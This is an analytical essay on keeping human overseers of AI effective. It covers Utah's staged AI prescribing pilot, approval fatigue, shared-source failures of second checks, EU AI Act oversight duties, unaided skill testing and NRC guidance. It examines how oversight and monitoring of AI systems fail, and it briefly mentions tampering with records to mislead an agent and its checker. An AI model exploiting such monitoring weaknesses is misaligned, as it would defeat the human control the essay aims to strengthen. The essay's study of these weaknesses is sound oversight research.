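### Utah's shrinking review

A new AI may need more checking than one with a long record. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is open to adults without severe acne and runs until 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, based on photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data.

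For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) also describes these three stages. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, set its threshold at 250 reviewed prescriptions in each drug class (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about that pilot. The state replied in April with *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

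Reducing review in stages is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, and acne cream is a sensible place to start. But the early stages cannot rule out rare errors. If the physicians find no wrong prescriptions among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they find none among the 500 in the second stage, the upper limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians recognise every mistake, although in the first stage they review a prescription the AI has already written. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If they saw the recommendation first, some of that agreement may be automation bias.

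The weekly sample may be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a physician samples 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of prescriptions are wrong. The sample will contain at least one wrong prescription in about 18% of weeks. If the physician recognises only half of the wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one falls to just under 10% a week, so the first discovery would take more than ten weeks on average. Physicians could also choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, which would show whether they can still spot a mistake.

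Bilal and colleagues propose a more demanding way to extend an AI's authority. For each level of autonomy, their "operational assurance contract" specifies the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must provide, the independent checks it must pass and how people can reverse its actions. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a network's configuration. A hospital that copied Utah's stages could similarly decide in advance what would bring back full approval, such as two harmful errors in a month or a new version of the AI.

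### When checks become ritual

Operators may learn to click through any procedure they repeat often enough. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. Varone and colleagues interviewed a programmer who examines AI-written code only when the results fail a "sniff test". Double-checking medicines in hospitals became a similar formality when the first nurse told the second the answer. Gaube and colleagues warn that symbolic oversight can create an illusion of control, which may be worse than having no check if it persuades managers to remove another safeguard.

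One reply is to ask people for fewer and better judgements. Software can check properties that need no judgement, such as whether a proposed altitude is within the permitted range, and group related actions so the operator reviews them together. Stein also proposes auditing people's recorded disagreements to see whether they have substance or merely repeat a formula.

Bye suggests, as a possibly "too wild" idea, that an adviser could randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators active. This might work in a simulator, but in a live control room it would add to the errors operators are already supposed to catch.

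Measuring the checks can also turn them into a formality. If managers expect operators to override 5% of recommendations, operators can reach the target by changing details that do not matter. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that detailed records of people's reviews are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them in performance evaluations. Removing names, as airlines do with shared flight data, would ease this concern but hide which operators need practice.

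The objection is strongest against rules that require only a click or a signature. An independent first answer is harder to fake because the operator has nothing to copy and the organisation can later compare it with the correct answer.

### When there is no time to check

In an emergency, a careful check can do more harm than the error it might catch. Stein designed his controls for reviews that last months, so a cockpit or an emergency department cannot use them unchanged. Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload among the reasons a controller's oversight may fail, and the full procedure would add to that workload.

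How an operator checks a recommendation should depend on the time available. In Gaube and colleagues' example, one AI tool predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which leaves a planner time to record a judgement and inspect the evidence. Another tool recommends how to avoid a possible collision, and the controller may have only seconds to act. For urgent cases, the organisation has to test the tool, train people and agree on a default action beforehand, then review the decision afterwards to help prevent later accidents.

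Operators could also start using an emergency exemption from checking on every busy shift. A clearer rule would define urgency by the time left before harm, and the organisation would count how often operators used the exemption. A planning office that used it for a third of its recommendations would probably need more staff or earlier predictions.

### When both checks rely on the same wrong source

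A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistake. Gaube and colleagues have controllers compare the AI's output with flight strips, which carry the details of each flight, and with alerts from ground staff. But the strips generally draw on the same flight-plan data as the AI. If the planned route is wrong in the database, the AI and the strip may agree and both be wrong. Radar or a call to the pilot would give the controller separate evidence of where the aircraft is going.

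Suppose 20 of an AI's recommendations are wrong, 12 because of faulty reasoning and 8 because of a faulty data source. A second tool that uses the same source might catch 90% of the reasoning errors and none of the data errors, or about 11 of the 20. Adding a third tool of the same kind would raise the total only to about 12, even if it reasoned independently of the second. If the organisation instead added a separate measurement that revealed half of the data errors, the total would rise to about 15.

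The separate measurement can be simple. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot. A second AI that read the same patient's answers would not have this measurement either.

Stein points out that errors shared by several conclusions may remain invisible when people review the conclusions one at a time. Grounding helps because, if every recommendation names its sources, an organisation that discovers a faulty document can find all the conclusions that relied on it. But a link to a faulty document looks just like a link to a sound one. Bilal and colleagues include deliberate tampering with operational evidence among the threats to AI agents, so an attacker might mislead both the agent and its human checker by altering a single record.

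Before an organisation relies on a second check, it can look for data sources that the check shares with the AI. It can list the sources behind the AI, the backup tool and the operator's display, then corrupt one at a time in a simulator and see who notices.

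## Proposed rules for keeping checkers skilled over time

Rules for checking a single recommendation work only if the operator knows enough to judge it. Lawmakers, researchers and hospitals have proposed ways to help operators keep that skill over the years, but most are untested.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

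As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once the AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it. A regulator could argue that Article 26 already covers this, because an overseer who has lost the skill no longer has the necessary competence. But without a required test or pass mark, an organisation could cite qualifications its staff earned ten years ago. Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course that included evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

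The EU weakened a related duty in July 2026. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires them only to support the development of AI literacy. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for small firms. Even that duty would not have kept a radiologist able to read a mammogram without help.

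The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. If a type of AI is already on the market on the relevant date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital could therefore use a diagnostic AI first sold in 2027 for years before the Act required the hospital to have competent overseers.

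Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation, but the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the duty to appoint competent overseers does not carry over, and the licensing rules for pilots and controllers would have to ensure that overseers are competent. The amending regulation excludes systems that only assist users or make a service more efficient, so a supplier might argue that its traffic-planning tool has no safety function. The tool would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

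The European Commission is responsible for writing guidelines on how to apply both articles. It could use those guidelines to ask for regular tests of unaided performance.

### Testing people with and without the tool

Gan and Gan have proposed a way to run such tests, which they present as a set of questions for an organisation to ask and not as a validated standard. For people who plan air traffic, it might work like this:

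1. Name the error, how soon people must catch it, and what information they would still have without the tool. The error might be a reroute that overloads a sector, which planners must catch within ten minutes from flight plans and radar.
2. Collect cases for which the right answer is known. If real errors are too rare, plant seeded errors among cases that experts have verified.
3. Have the same people judge new cases with the tool and without it, and count false alarms as well as misses.
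4. Repeat the test after different intervals, and record how much practice and training each person really had in between.
5. Measure how long trainees take to become competent. Until then, the organisation has to manage with the skill it already has.

Test cases should resemble those people would face if the tool failed. For example, a planning tool might fail because a new airport has changed the traffic, so a test on last year's routes would make planners look better prepared than they are.

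Gan and Gan would score the tool by itself on the same cases. In the middle case of their simulation, the tool's own d′² is 6.25, and people and tool together should find 91% of errors. Suppose a real test finds that they catch only 80%. Their joint d′² is then about 6.2, no better than the tool's alone, so the people are adding nothing. They may be noticing the same things as the tool, or they may be deferring to it, and the test cannot tell which. (If the tool gives only a pass or a fail instead of a graded score, some of the shortfall comes from that.)

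Testing the tool repeatedly on recent work also lets the organisation start retraining people if the tool's score drops, before it fails outright. A drop may mean the tool has been missing errors for some time without anyone noticing.

Testing the same people repeatedly shows how fast their skill fades. Gan and Gan treat a person's capability at each test as what survived from the last test plus what practice and training added. If it falls from 2.46 to 2.09 over a period with no practice, 85% has survived. Chance can distort this figure, because somebody who was lucky on the first test will probably score lower on the second without having lost any skill. The remedy is to split each test in half and use one half to correct for luck in the other.

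### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25 for people who find half of the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14, which corresponds to finding 31% to 69% of errors at that false-alarm rate. Using 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases when false alarms are rare.

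A test with 200 cases can show that these people fall well short of 90% detection, which would take a d′ of about 2.93. It is far too small to show that one person has lost 15% of their capability, the loss per period in the simulation. By the standard formula, an organisation would have to test about 70 people twice for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of that size. After five periods without practice, testing about five people would be enough to detect the loss, if they all lost skill at the same rate. But the organisation would have relied on weakened checkers in the meantime.

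At five minutes a case, a 200-case test takes nearly 17 hours, and repeating it with the tool doubles that. Most organisations would probably have to spread the cases over several months and judge teams instead of individuals.

### Working without the AI on some cases

A simpler proposal is to withhold the AI's output on a random share of real work, perhaps one case in ten. In *How does your organization know it's wrong — when AI does the knowing?*, Johnson expects this to maintain people's skills and provide an ongoing record of their unaided judgement. Random selection matters because operators might otherwise practise only on easy cases or quiet days.

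Nobody seems to have tested whether doing one case in ten without AI is enough, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt it. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection fell. If the AI caused that fall, one case in ten is unlikely to be enough. If the doctors had only changed their habits, they may need something other than extra practice.

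The running record would also build up slowly. A hospital that does 3,000 colonoscopies a year would get 300 unaided ones. Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one takes about 820 colonoscopies in each group, so the hospital would need nearly three years of results. The proposal assumes, as a reader of Johnson's essay commented, that people learned the work before the AI arrived. New staff might need far more unaided cases to build a skill than experienced colleagues need to keep it.

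Withholding a better tool can also harm the people it would have helped. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those without it. If a programme screened 100,000 women and withheld the AI for one in ten, it would find about 14 fewer cancers at that screening. Some of these cancers would be found later and some might never have caused harm, but a few women would probably be worse off.

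Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how it affects detection on ordinary days. Suppose an AI raises detection from 70% to 80% and is unavailable 1% of the time. Without practice, people's unaided detection would fall to 50%, but doing one case in ten without the AI keeps it at 70%. Out of 10,000 errors, withholding the AI lets through about 100 more, while the retained skill catches only about 20 more during outages. The gains would offset the losses if outages took up 5% of the time, or if the retained skill raised detection by about one percentage point while the AI was working. The second condition is not hard to meet. In the mammography experiment, experience helped readers mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Errors during an outage may also do more harm than others, for example if the same storm disabled a planning tool and closed half the airspace.

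A hospital can avoid much of the harm by using an independent-first check, because this delays the AI's output instead of withholding it. This works well for a stored image such as a mammogram. In a colonoscopy, though, the AI would have to show its finding before the doctor moved on to the next stretch of bowel. Because people may try less hard when they know help is coming, the hospital would still need some cases with no AI at all to measure unaided performance.

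### Whether a simulator can replace live practice

Practice on simulated or recorded cases puts no patient or passenger at risk. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education, which found that simulation with deliberate practice (focused repetition with feedback) taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A simulator can also present AI mistakes much more often than live work does. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator has to review about 5,000 live recommendations to see 50 wrong ones, but only about 100 in a simulator where half the advice is wrong.

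But people who practise with so many errors may object more readily without getting better at telling good advice from bad, as happened with volunteers who searched luggage images when targets were common. Trainers should therefore include some long sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Simulators also contain only the failures trainers have thought of, which may be why practice with puzzling instruments did not seem to help the Boeing 747 pilots. Gan and Gan think organisations have to find out for each task whether exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

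They also suggest assigning training at random to see whether it prevents the loss of skill. For example, half of a hospital's radiologists could read 20 recorded mammograms a week without AI, with feedback on each one, while the other half read 20 live ones without AI. If both groups did equally well on new cases a year later, the hospital would have little reason to keep withholding the AI from patients. For now, simulators seem better for practising rare failures, but it is less clear that they can replace ordinary work, in which an operator also learns what normal looks like.

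### What hospitals and medical societies are doing

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that some hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital system, applies what it calls a scrutiny framework to every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*.

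Vetting can keep a badly designed tool away from trainees, but a tool's effect on their skills also depends on how they use it over the following months. A hospital could go further and withhold AI until trainees pass an unaided test. The Polish comparison of trainees is a reason for caution about withholding it, because if the AI's feedback helped the three doctors who trained with it, a delay would slow other trainees' learning.

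Medical societies can set expectations for a whole specialty. For example, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has a curriculum on AI. A course can teach doctors where an AI tends to fail, but only later tests can show whether they still find polyps without it.

### Deciding which jobs to keep

An organisation can also decide, before buying an AI, that a person should keep doing the work. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a five-question procedure for this, designed at the AI research lab of the bank Santander. The first question a role fails determines what happens to that role.

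| Question | If the role fails |
|---|---|
| Would automation bring a net benefit of at least 15%? | Keep the human role |
| Is the risk of losing unwritten knowledge acceptable? | Keep the human role |
| Could the organisation still cope with failures and new threats? | Keep the human role |
| Is the risk from present or future regulation acceptable? | The AI does the work and a person supervises |
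| Would customers and staff keep their trust in the organisation? | The AI assists and a person decides |

The last four questions each produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and a role fails a question if it scores 0.70 or more. A role that passes all five still gets a human supervisor if the weighted average of its scores is 0.60 or more. In the worked examples, the bank could automate invoice entry but should keep people in incident triage, which scores only 0.08 for unwritten knowledge but 0.82 for the risk to resilience. An ordinary calculation of costs and savings would have favoured automating both.

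The score for unwritten knowledge does not protect critical roles that are fully documented, which is a weakness for high-reliability organisations. It gives a weight of 0.4 to how hard the work is to write down, 0.3 to how hard the loss would be to reverse and 0.3 to how critical the role is. A fully documented role can therefore score no more than 0.6, so it always passes. But operators can lose a skill even when a manual describes every step. The accountants who could no longer do their fixed-asset work had been relying on software that followed fixed rules. The question about coping with failures might still protect a reactor operator's job.

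The procedure also treats a human supervisor as a safeguard without testing the supervisor's ability. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues add a warning for processes in which automated tasks take up at least 80% of the working time, unless regulation requires a person to take part in one of the tasks. In their example, AI handles four of the five steps in issuing a loan, and a person supervises the fifth because regulation requires it. The bank would get no warning even if that person could no longer judge a loan.

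The lab set the weights by internal consensus, and a comparison with the outcomes of past automation decisions has not yet produced results. Two analysts could also score the same role differently. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that an institution could adjust the settings until it got the answer it wanted, and they propose that it record and sign every change. Even so, an organisation that goes through the questions has to think about the skills it could lose while it still employs people who have them.

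### The case for letting some skills go

One argument against preserving every skill is that many human checks work badly. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at the US hospital system Penn Medicine, told a panel that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms, and that there are not enough of them anyway. He said that relying on a human in the loop for safety is not sustainable, Becker's Health IT (2026) reported. If people add nothing to an AI's accuracy, keeping them costs money and may persuade managers that they have a safeguard when they don't.

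Strict targets also require much more human skill. By Gan and Gan's formula, people who had to catch 99% of errors without the tool, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would need a capability of 15.5, more than six times what the middle organisation in the simulation keeps. A second tool or a safe pause may take fewer resources, and Gan and Gan accept that an organisation with enough other protection may need no human reserve.

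Earlier technologies offer some reassurance. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think people's role alongside AI should be "redesigned rather than defended". Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology could deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

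On this view, an organisation should preserve a skill only if tests show that people improve on the AI's accuracy, or if nothing else would protect the public when the AI fails. It should automate the rest openly, without naming a human checker who cannot do the job. Regulators would then require organisations to show how many errors they catch, instead of requiring a human to be present. A hospital might have to show that it stops 95% of specified dosing errors, including on days when its main software is down. It could do this by using pharmacists or a second program, or by holding prescriptions back. The new US rules for self-reliant reactors apply similar logic.

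Letting a skill go is a better policy than requiring a signature from somebody who has lost it, but the historical examples support this policy less well than they seem to. Students who use calculators still learn arithmetic, and a calculator hardly ever gives a wrong answer. Open surgery became less necessary only after many years, and until then patients with complications depended on surgeons who could still do it. An organisation should therefore let a skill go only after its replacement has coped with real failures, and should be slower to give up skills that take years to rebuild.

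Tests of error detection also cover only the errors that a regulator has specified, whereas an experienced person may notice others. And experts have to verify the test cases and plant realistic mistakes. If every hospital let its last skilled mammogram readers retire, nobody could set the test. A small group of specialists might be enough, provided they kept doing difficult cases themselves.

The policy could set different requirements for people who work side by side. Controllers would have to keep their skill at separating aircraft without the software. The planners who schedule traffic an hour ahead might be able to let their own skills lapse, if they can stop departures whenever the software fails and another safeguard catches its mistakes while it is running.

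## How the proposals compare with existing practice

Most of the proposed rules have precedents in nuclear plants, aviation or airport security, but few of them bind the people who check AI. In the table, "law" means a legal duty, "guidance" means official advice, and "proposal" means an idea that researchers have published but no regulator seems to have adopted.

| Function | Existing practice | Version for people who check AI | Status of the AI version |
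|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Reactor operators work 56 or 60 hours a quarter; airline pilots make three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | A minimum number of checks without the AI | Proposal |
| Unaided testing | Reactor operators take an operating test every year | Regular tests with the AI off, on cases with known answers | Proposal; some NRC guidance for control-room designs |
| Planted errors | Simulated faults at nuclear plants; false weapon images at airports | Wrong AI output hidden among real cases | Proposal |
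| Supervised return after a lapse | 40 hours under a licensed colleague; takeoffs and landings under a check pilot | Supervised checking for anyone who falls below the minimum | Proposal |
| Independent verification | A second person establishes a valve's position alone | The operator records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Proposal |
| Authority to stop | Any worker can halt a job that looks unsafe | Overseers can override or stop the AI | EU law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
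| Incident reporting | Aviation staff report near misses in confidence | Makers of high-risk AI report serious incidents | EU law for serious incidents; missing for near misses |
| Outside inspection | NRC inspectors observe control-room work and requalification | Independent audits of how people and AI work together | Proposal |

The law covers what overseers may do and what makers must report, but not yet how overseers keep their skill. Gan and Gan suggest copying three parts of the reactor rules together: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Stein proposes using hidden errors and independent audits for staff who use AI to review nuclear safety documents.

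The guidance in the second row is NUREG-0711, which NRC staff use to review control-room designs. According to Stein, it calls for applicants to justify what they automate and to demonstrate that operators can take manual control when the automation fails. It could apply to an AI adviser in a new control room. But applicants give this demonstration before the plant opens, and Stein warns that people who check an AI carefully at first may check it less carefully after two years of reliable advice.

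### Hours worked and errors caught

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult goals of oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors while it is running, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The rules for pilots and reactor operators mainly cover the ability to take over or do the job by hand. A bad reroute, unlike a disconnected autopilot, gives no signal that something is wrong, so hours in the role are a poorer guide to whether someone can check an AI than to whether they can take over.

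Gan and Gan would base the minimum amount of practice on a target for the share of errors people should catch without the checker. In the middle case of their simulation, people have a capability of 2.46, which is enough to catch half of the errors unaided. They lose 15% of it each period, so practice and training have to replace about 0.37. If tests showed that 100 unaided checks with feedback added 0.2, the minimum would be about 185 checks per period. A 90% target requires a capability of 8.31, which would raise the minimum to about 620 checks.

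The gain of 0.2 is invented, and no organisation seems to have measured a real one for this kind of work. Until one does, a detection target can show that people have too little skill but not how much practice would restore it. Counting hours also lets a plant prove compliance from its duty roster, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. An organisation with a detection target has to build a test, keep the cases secret and defend them as realistic. A sensible start would be to require a fixed number of unaided checks and raise it if test results fall.

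### Licences and who can withdraw them

The NRC can take away a reactor operator's licence. In 2025 it issued 71 escalated enforcement actions against organisations and individuals, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. These actions show that the NRC uses its powers, but they cover serious violations of many kinds, so the total does not measure how often operators lacked skill.

Most people who check AI hold no licence for that task. A radiologist has a licence to practise medicine, but renewing it does not normally involve finding cancers that an AI has missed. The NRC has the same gap. Stein points out that its human-factors guidance covers how the agency judges other organisations' automation, but not how its own reviewers use AI.

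US mammography already has a recency rule. Under federal rules, a radiologist who reads mammograms must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months. One who falls short can return after reading up to 240 under supervision. The rules predate today's AI, and a mammogram counts the same whether or not the radiologist had AI help. If regulators required radiologists to judge 96 of the 960 before seeing any AI output, they would have a recency rule for unaided reading with little extra work. Whether 96 is enough would still need testing.

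A new licence for every AI tool would be excessive, because many people use several tools and the tools change quickly. Hospitals could instead use the permission they already give doctors to perform particular procedures, and make it depend on passing a test without AI. But a hospital would lose a working doctor whenever it enforced the rule. Individual licensing makes more sense where one missed error can kill many people and nothing else would catch it, as in air traffic control.

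### What the NRC found in its own guidance

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, by the Southwest Research Institute, appeared in October 2024 and covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient" and says more guidance might help in some areas.

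Nuclear Engineering International reports that the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category covers periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides assume that a person does the work. Most of the regulations themselves require only that the work be done, whether or not a person does it. This flexibility makes AI easier to adopt, but it also means that a plant could hand routine tests to software without considering what its technicians learned by doing them.

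Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists the last category, training and human factors, only as "miscellaneous topics". The institute left two questions open: whether operators should train only on controls that people still operate, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back to them. The answers depend on each other, because a plant that installs the switch but drops training on the tasks the AI has taken over will hand control to somebody who is out of practice. Bainbridge's argument implies that operators need more training on those tasks.

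The institute's six recommendations do not mention operator training. Four call for guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and the documentation of computations. The other two call for a study of what other agencies have done and a pilot programme. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reported how NRC staff assessed them. The group advised each technical area to choose its own form of guidance, and put new regulations among the less desirable options. One follow-up listed in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* is a trial safety evaluation of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment.

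These priorities are defensible while AI at nuclear plants mostly searches documents. Some future plants may not need operators to take over, since a rule the NRC proposed in May for very small reactors would support autonomous operation, according to Pillsbury (2026). But plants that depend on people need answers to the training questions before an AI starts diagnosing faults in the control room. The NRC is still revising its operator licensing rules and could use the revision to settle whether operators may consult such an AI during their annual test.

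### When the AI changes

Operators can practise dealing with a stuck valve in a simulator because a stuck valve will behave next year much as it does now. Trainers can work out the important failures from physics, design documents and past accidents. The errors of a machine-learning system are harder to list in advance, because they depend on patterns in its training data that even its makers may not know about. An update can also remove some errors and introduce others.

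Operators can therefore miss more errors after an update that improves the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, always in ways that its operators have learned to expect, and they catch 80% of these errors and miss four. A new version is wrong in only 15 cases, but 10 of these errors are of an unfamiliar kind. If the operators still catch 80% of the familiar errors but only 40% of the unfamiliar ones, they miss one familiar error and six unfamiliar ones, or seven in all.

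Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiments, an update that made an AI more accurate could make people and the AI perform worse together if the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. The participants did a simple online task, so the size of the effect in a hospital or control room is unknown.

High-reliability organisations already train people when equipment changes. Reactor requalification has to cover changes to the plant's design and procedures, and airlines teach pilots the differences between versions of an aircraft. An organisation could treat an AI update the same way. It would keep the old version in use while it ran the new one on several thousand stored cases with known answers. The cases that only the new version got wrong would become the next training exercise. In this respect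 AI is easier to prepare for than a reactor, because nobody can put a reactor through thousands of real accidents.

This works only if the supplier announces its updates and the organisation can delay them. The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that the pace of AI development was "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of their industry, as MeriTalk reported. A hospital that uses an AI over the internet may have less control over updates than a nuclear plant does. The US Food and Drug Administration expects makers of medical AI to test whether users rely on it too much, especially as its output changes, according to Henry, a human-factors specialist. But a maker's test cannot show how doctors at a particular hospital will respond to an update after a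 year with the previous version.

Limits on where the AI may operate can also help. In an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, participants suggested tight boundaries to keep an AI within the conditions it was trained on, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. The Southwest Research Institute wanted AI systems to detect inputs very unlike their training data. If the AI stops at such a boundary, the operator knows to take over, which is easier than noticing a confident mistake. These limits would not prevent mistakes on cases that look ordinary.

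The results of an unaided test stay comparable across updates because the operator does the same task without the AI each time. A test of how well people catch the AI's errors goes out of date when those errors change. If a supplier updates its model every month, an operator who passed such a test in January will have worked with 11 newer versions by the end of December. An organisation could keep an annual unaided test and add a short exercise whenever an update introduces a new kind of error.

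### A clinic that tests itself

Imagine a clinic that does 400 colonoscopies a month and withholds AI from one in ten, chosen at random. It wants to know whether its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland. The number of unaided colonoscopies it needs in each comparison period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the clinic an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the fall.

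A clinic that does 40 unaided colonoscopies a month would need 20.5 months to do 820. If detection had been at the lower rate throughout, doctors would by then have found no adenoma in about 49 patients examined without AI in whom they would once have found one. The clinic would also still have a one-in-five chance of missing the fall. If it had no records from before the AI arrived, it would need another 20.5 months to collect data for the first period, and by then the doctors' detection rate might already have changed.

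Records from before the AI was introduced can shorten the wait. With two years of them, covering 9,600 colonoscopies, the clinic would know its starting detection rate quite precisely and need only about 400 unaided colonoscopies afterwards, or ten months of data, assuming its patients have stayed much the same. A gradual decline is harder to detect. If the detection rate fell evenly from 28.4% to 22.4% over the period, the average would be only three percentage points below the starting rate. Detecting a difference that small takes about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period, or seven years of unaided data.

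The clinic could not use these results to judge individual doctors. If eight doctors shared the work equally, each would do five unaided colonoscopies a month and take almost 14 years to reach 820.

A planted-error test needs far fewer cases. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, detection rates of 28.4% and 22.4% mean that doctors detect adenomas in 71% and 56% of those patients. If the clinic showed doctors recordings that each contained a known adenoma, the same formula would require about 160 recordings per round. Most of the reduction comes from knowing which recordings contain an adenoma, because in live work the number of patients who have one also varies by chance. Each of the eight doctors could watch 20 recordings with an adenoma and 20 without, to count false alarms. At two minutes per recording, this would take each doctor 80 minutes, so the clinic could repeat the test every few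 months with new recordings of similar difficulty.

The clinic would still need some unaided colonoscopies to see whether good results on recordings carry over to patients, but it should not rely on those colonoscopies for early warning.

### What organisations can borrow

Organisations can readily use their existing method of independent verification to check AI. A doctor can read a scan before seeing the AI's answer, just as a second nurse can calculate a dose without hearing the first nurse's result.

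Organisations can easily give operators the authority to stop work, but operators find it harder to use. A sailor who halts flight operations usually reduces the danger, because the aircraft stop moving. But when a controller switches off a planning tool, the aircraft keep coming and people have to manage them without it. An operator who doubts that colleagues can cope may therefore leave a faulty AI running. Organisations should rehearse switching the AI off at the traffic levels they expect to face.

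Planted errors need a safeguard before anyone uses them in live work. Airport software can tell the screener that a weapon image was false as soon as the screener decides, and no passenger is at risk. A false reroute or dose is dangerous if the operator approves it, so the software would have to block it reliably before anybody acted on it. Where that is impossible, the test belongs in a simulator. Interviews can't replace the test, because operators may not do what they say they would. In a simulator study Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not.

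Supervised return also needs adapting. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a returning operator who reviews 12 an hour for 40 hours beside a colleague would see about five errors, too few for the colleague to judge whether the skill has come back. A shorter supervised period with 50 planted errors would be more informative.

Incident reports should record the AI's version and whether a person caught the error before it did harm. Every other hospital using the same version could then learn from one hospital's near miss, as nuclear plants learn from one another's faults. Staff would need protection from punishment, as in aviation, because many incidents would begin with someone trusting the AI too much.

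Most AI has no working equivalent of the outside inspections that test whether human checkers have kept their skill. NRC inspectors can watch a nuclear plant crew being tested on a simulator, but hospitals usually have no test of how many of an AI's errors their radiologists catch, so an inspector would have nothing to watch. The audits Stein proposes would examine whether staff had done their exercises without AI and how they had performed. Organisations would first have to run those exercises, which hardly any law currently requires.
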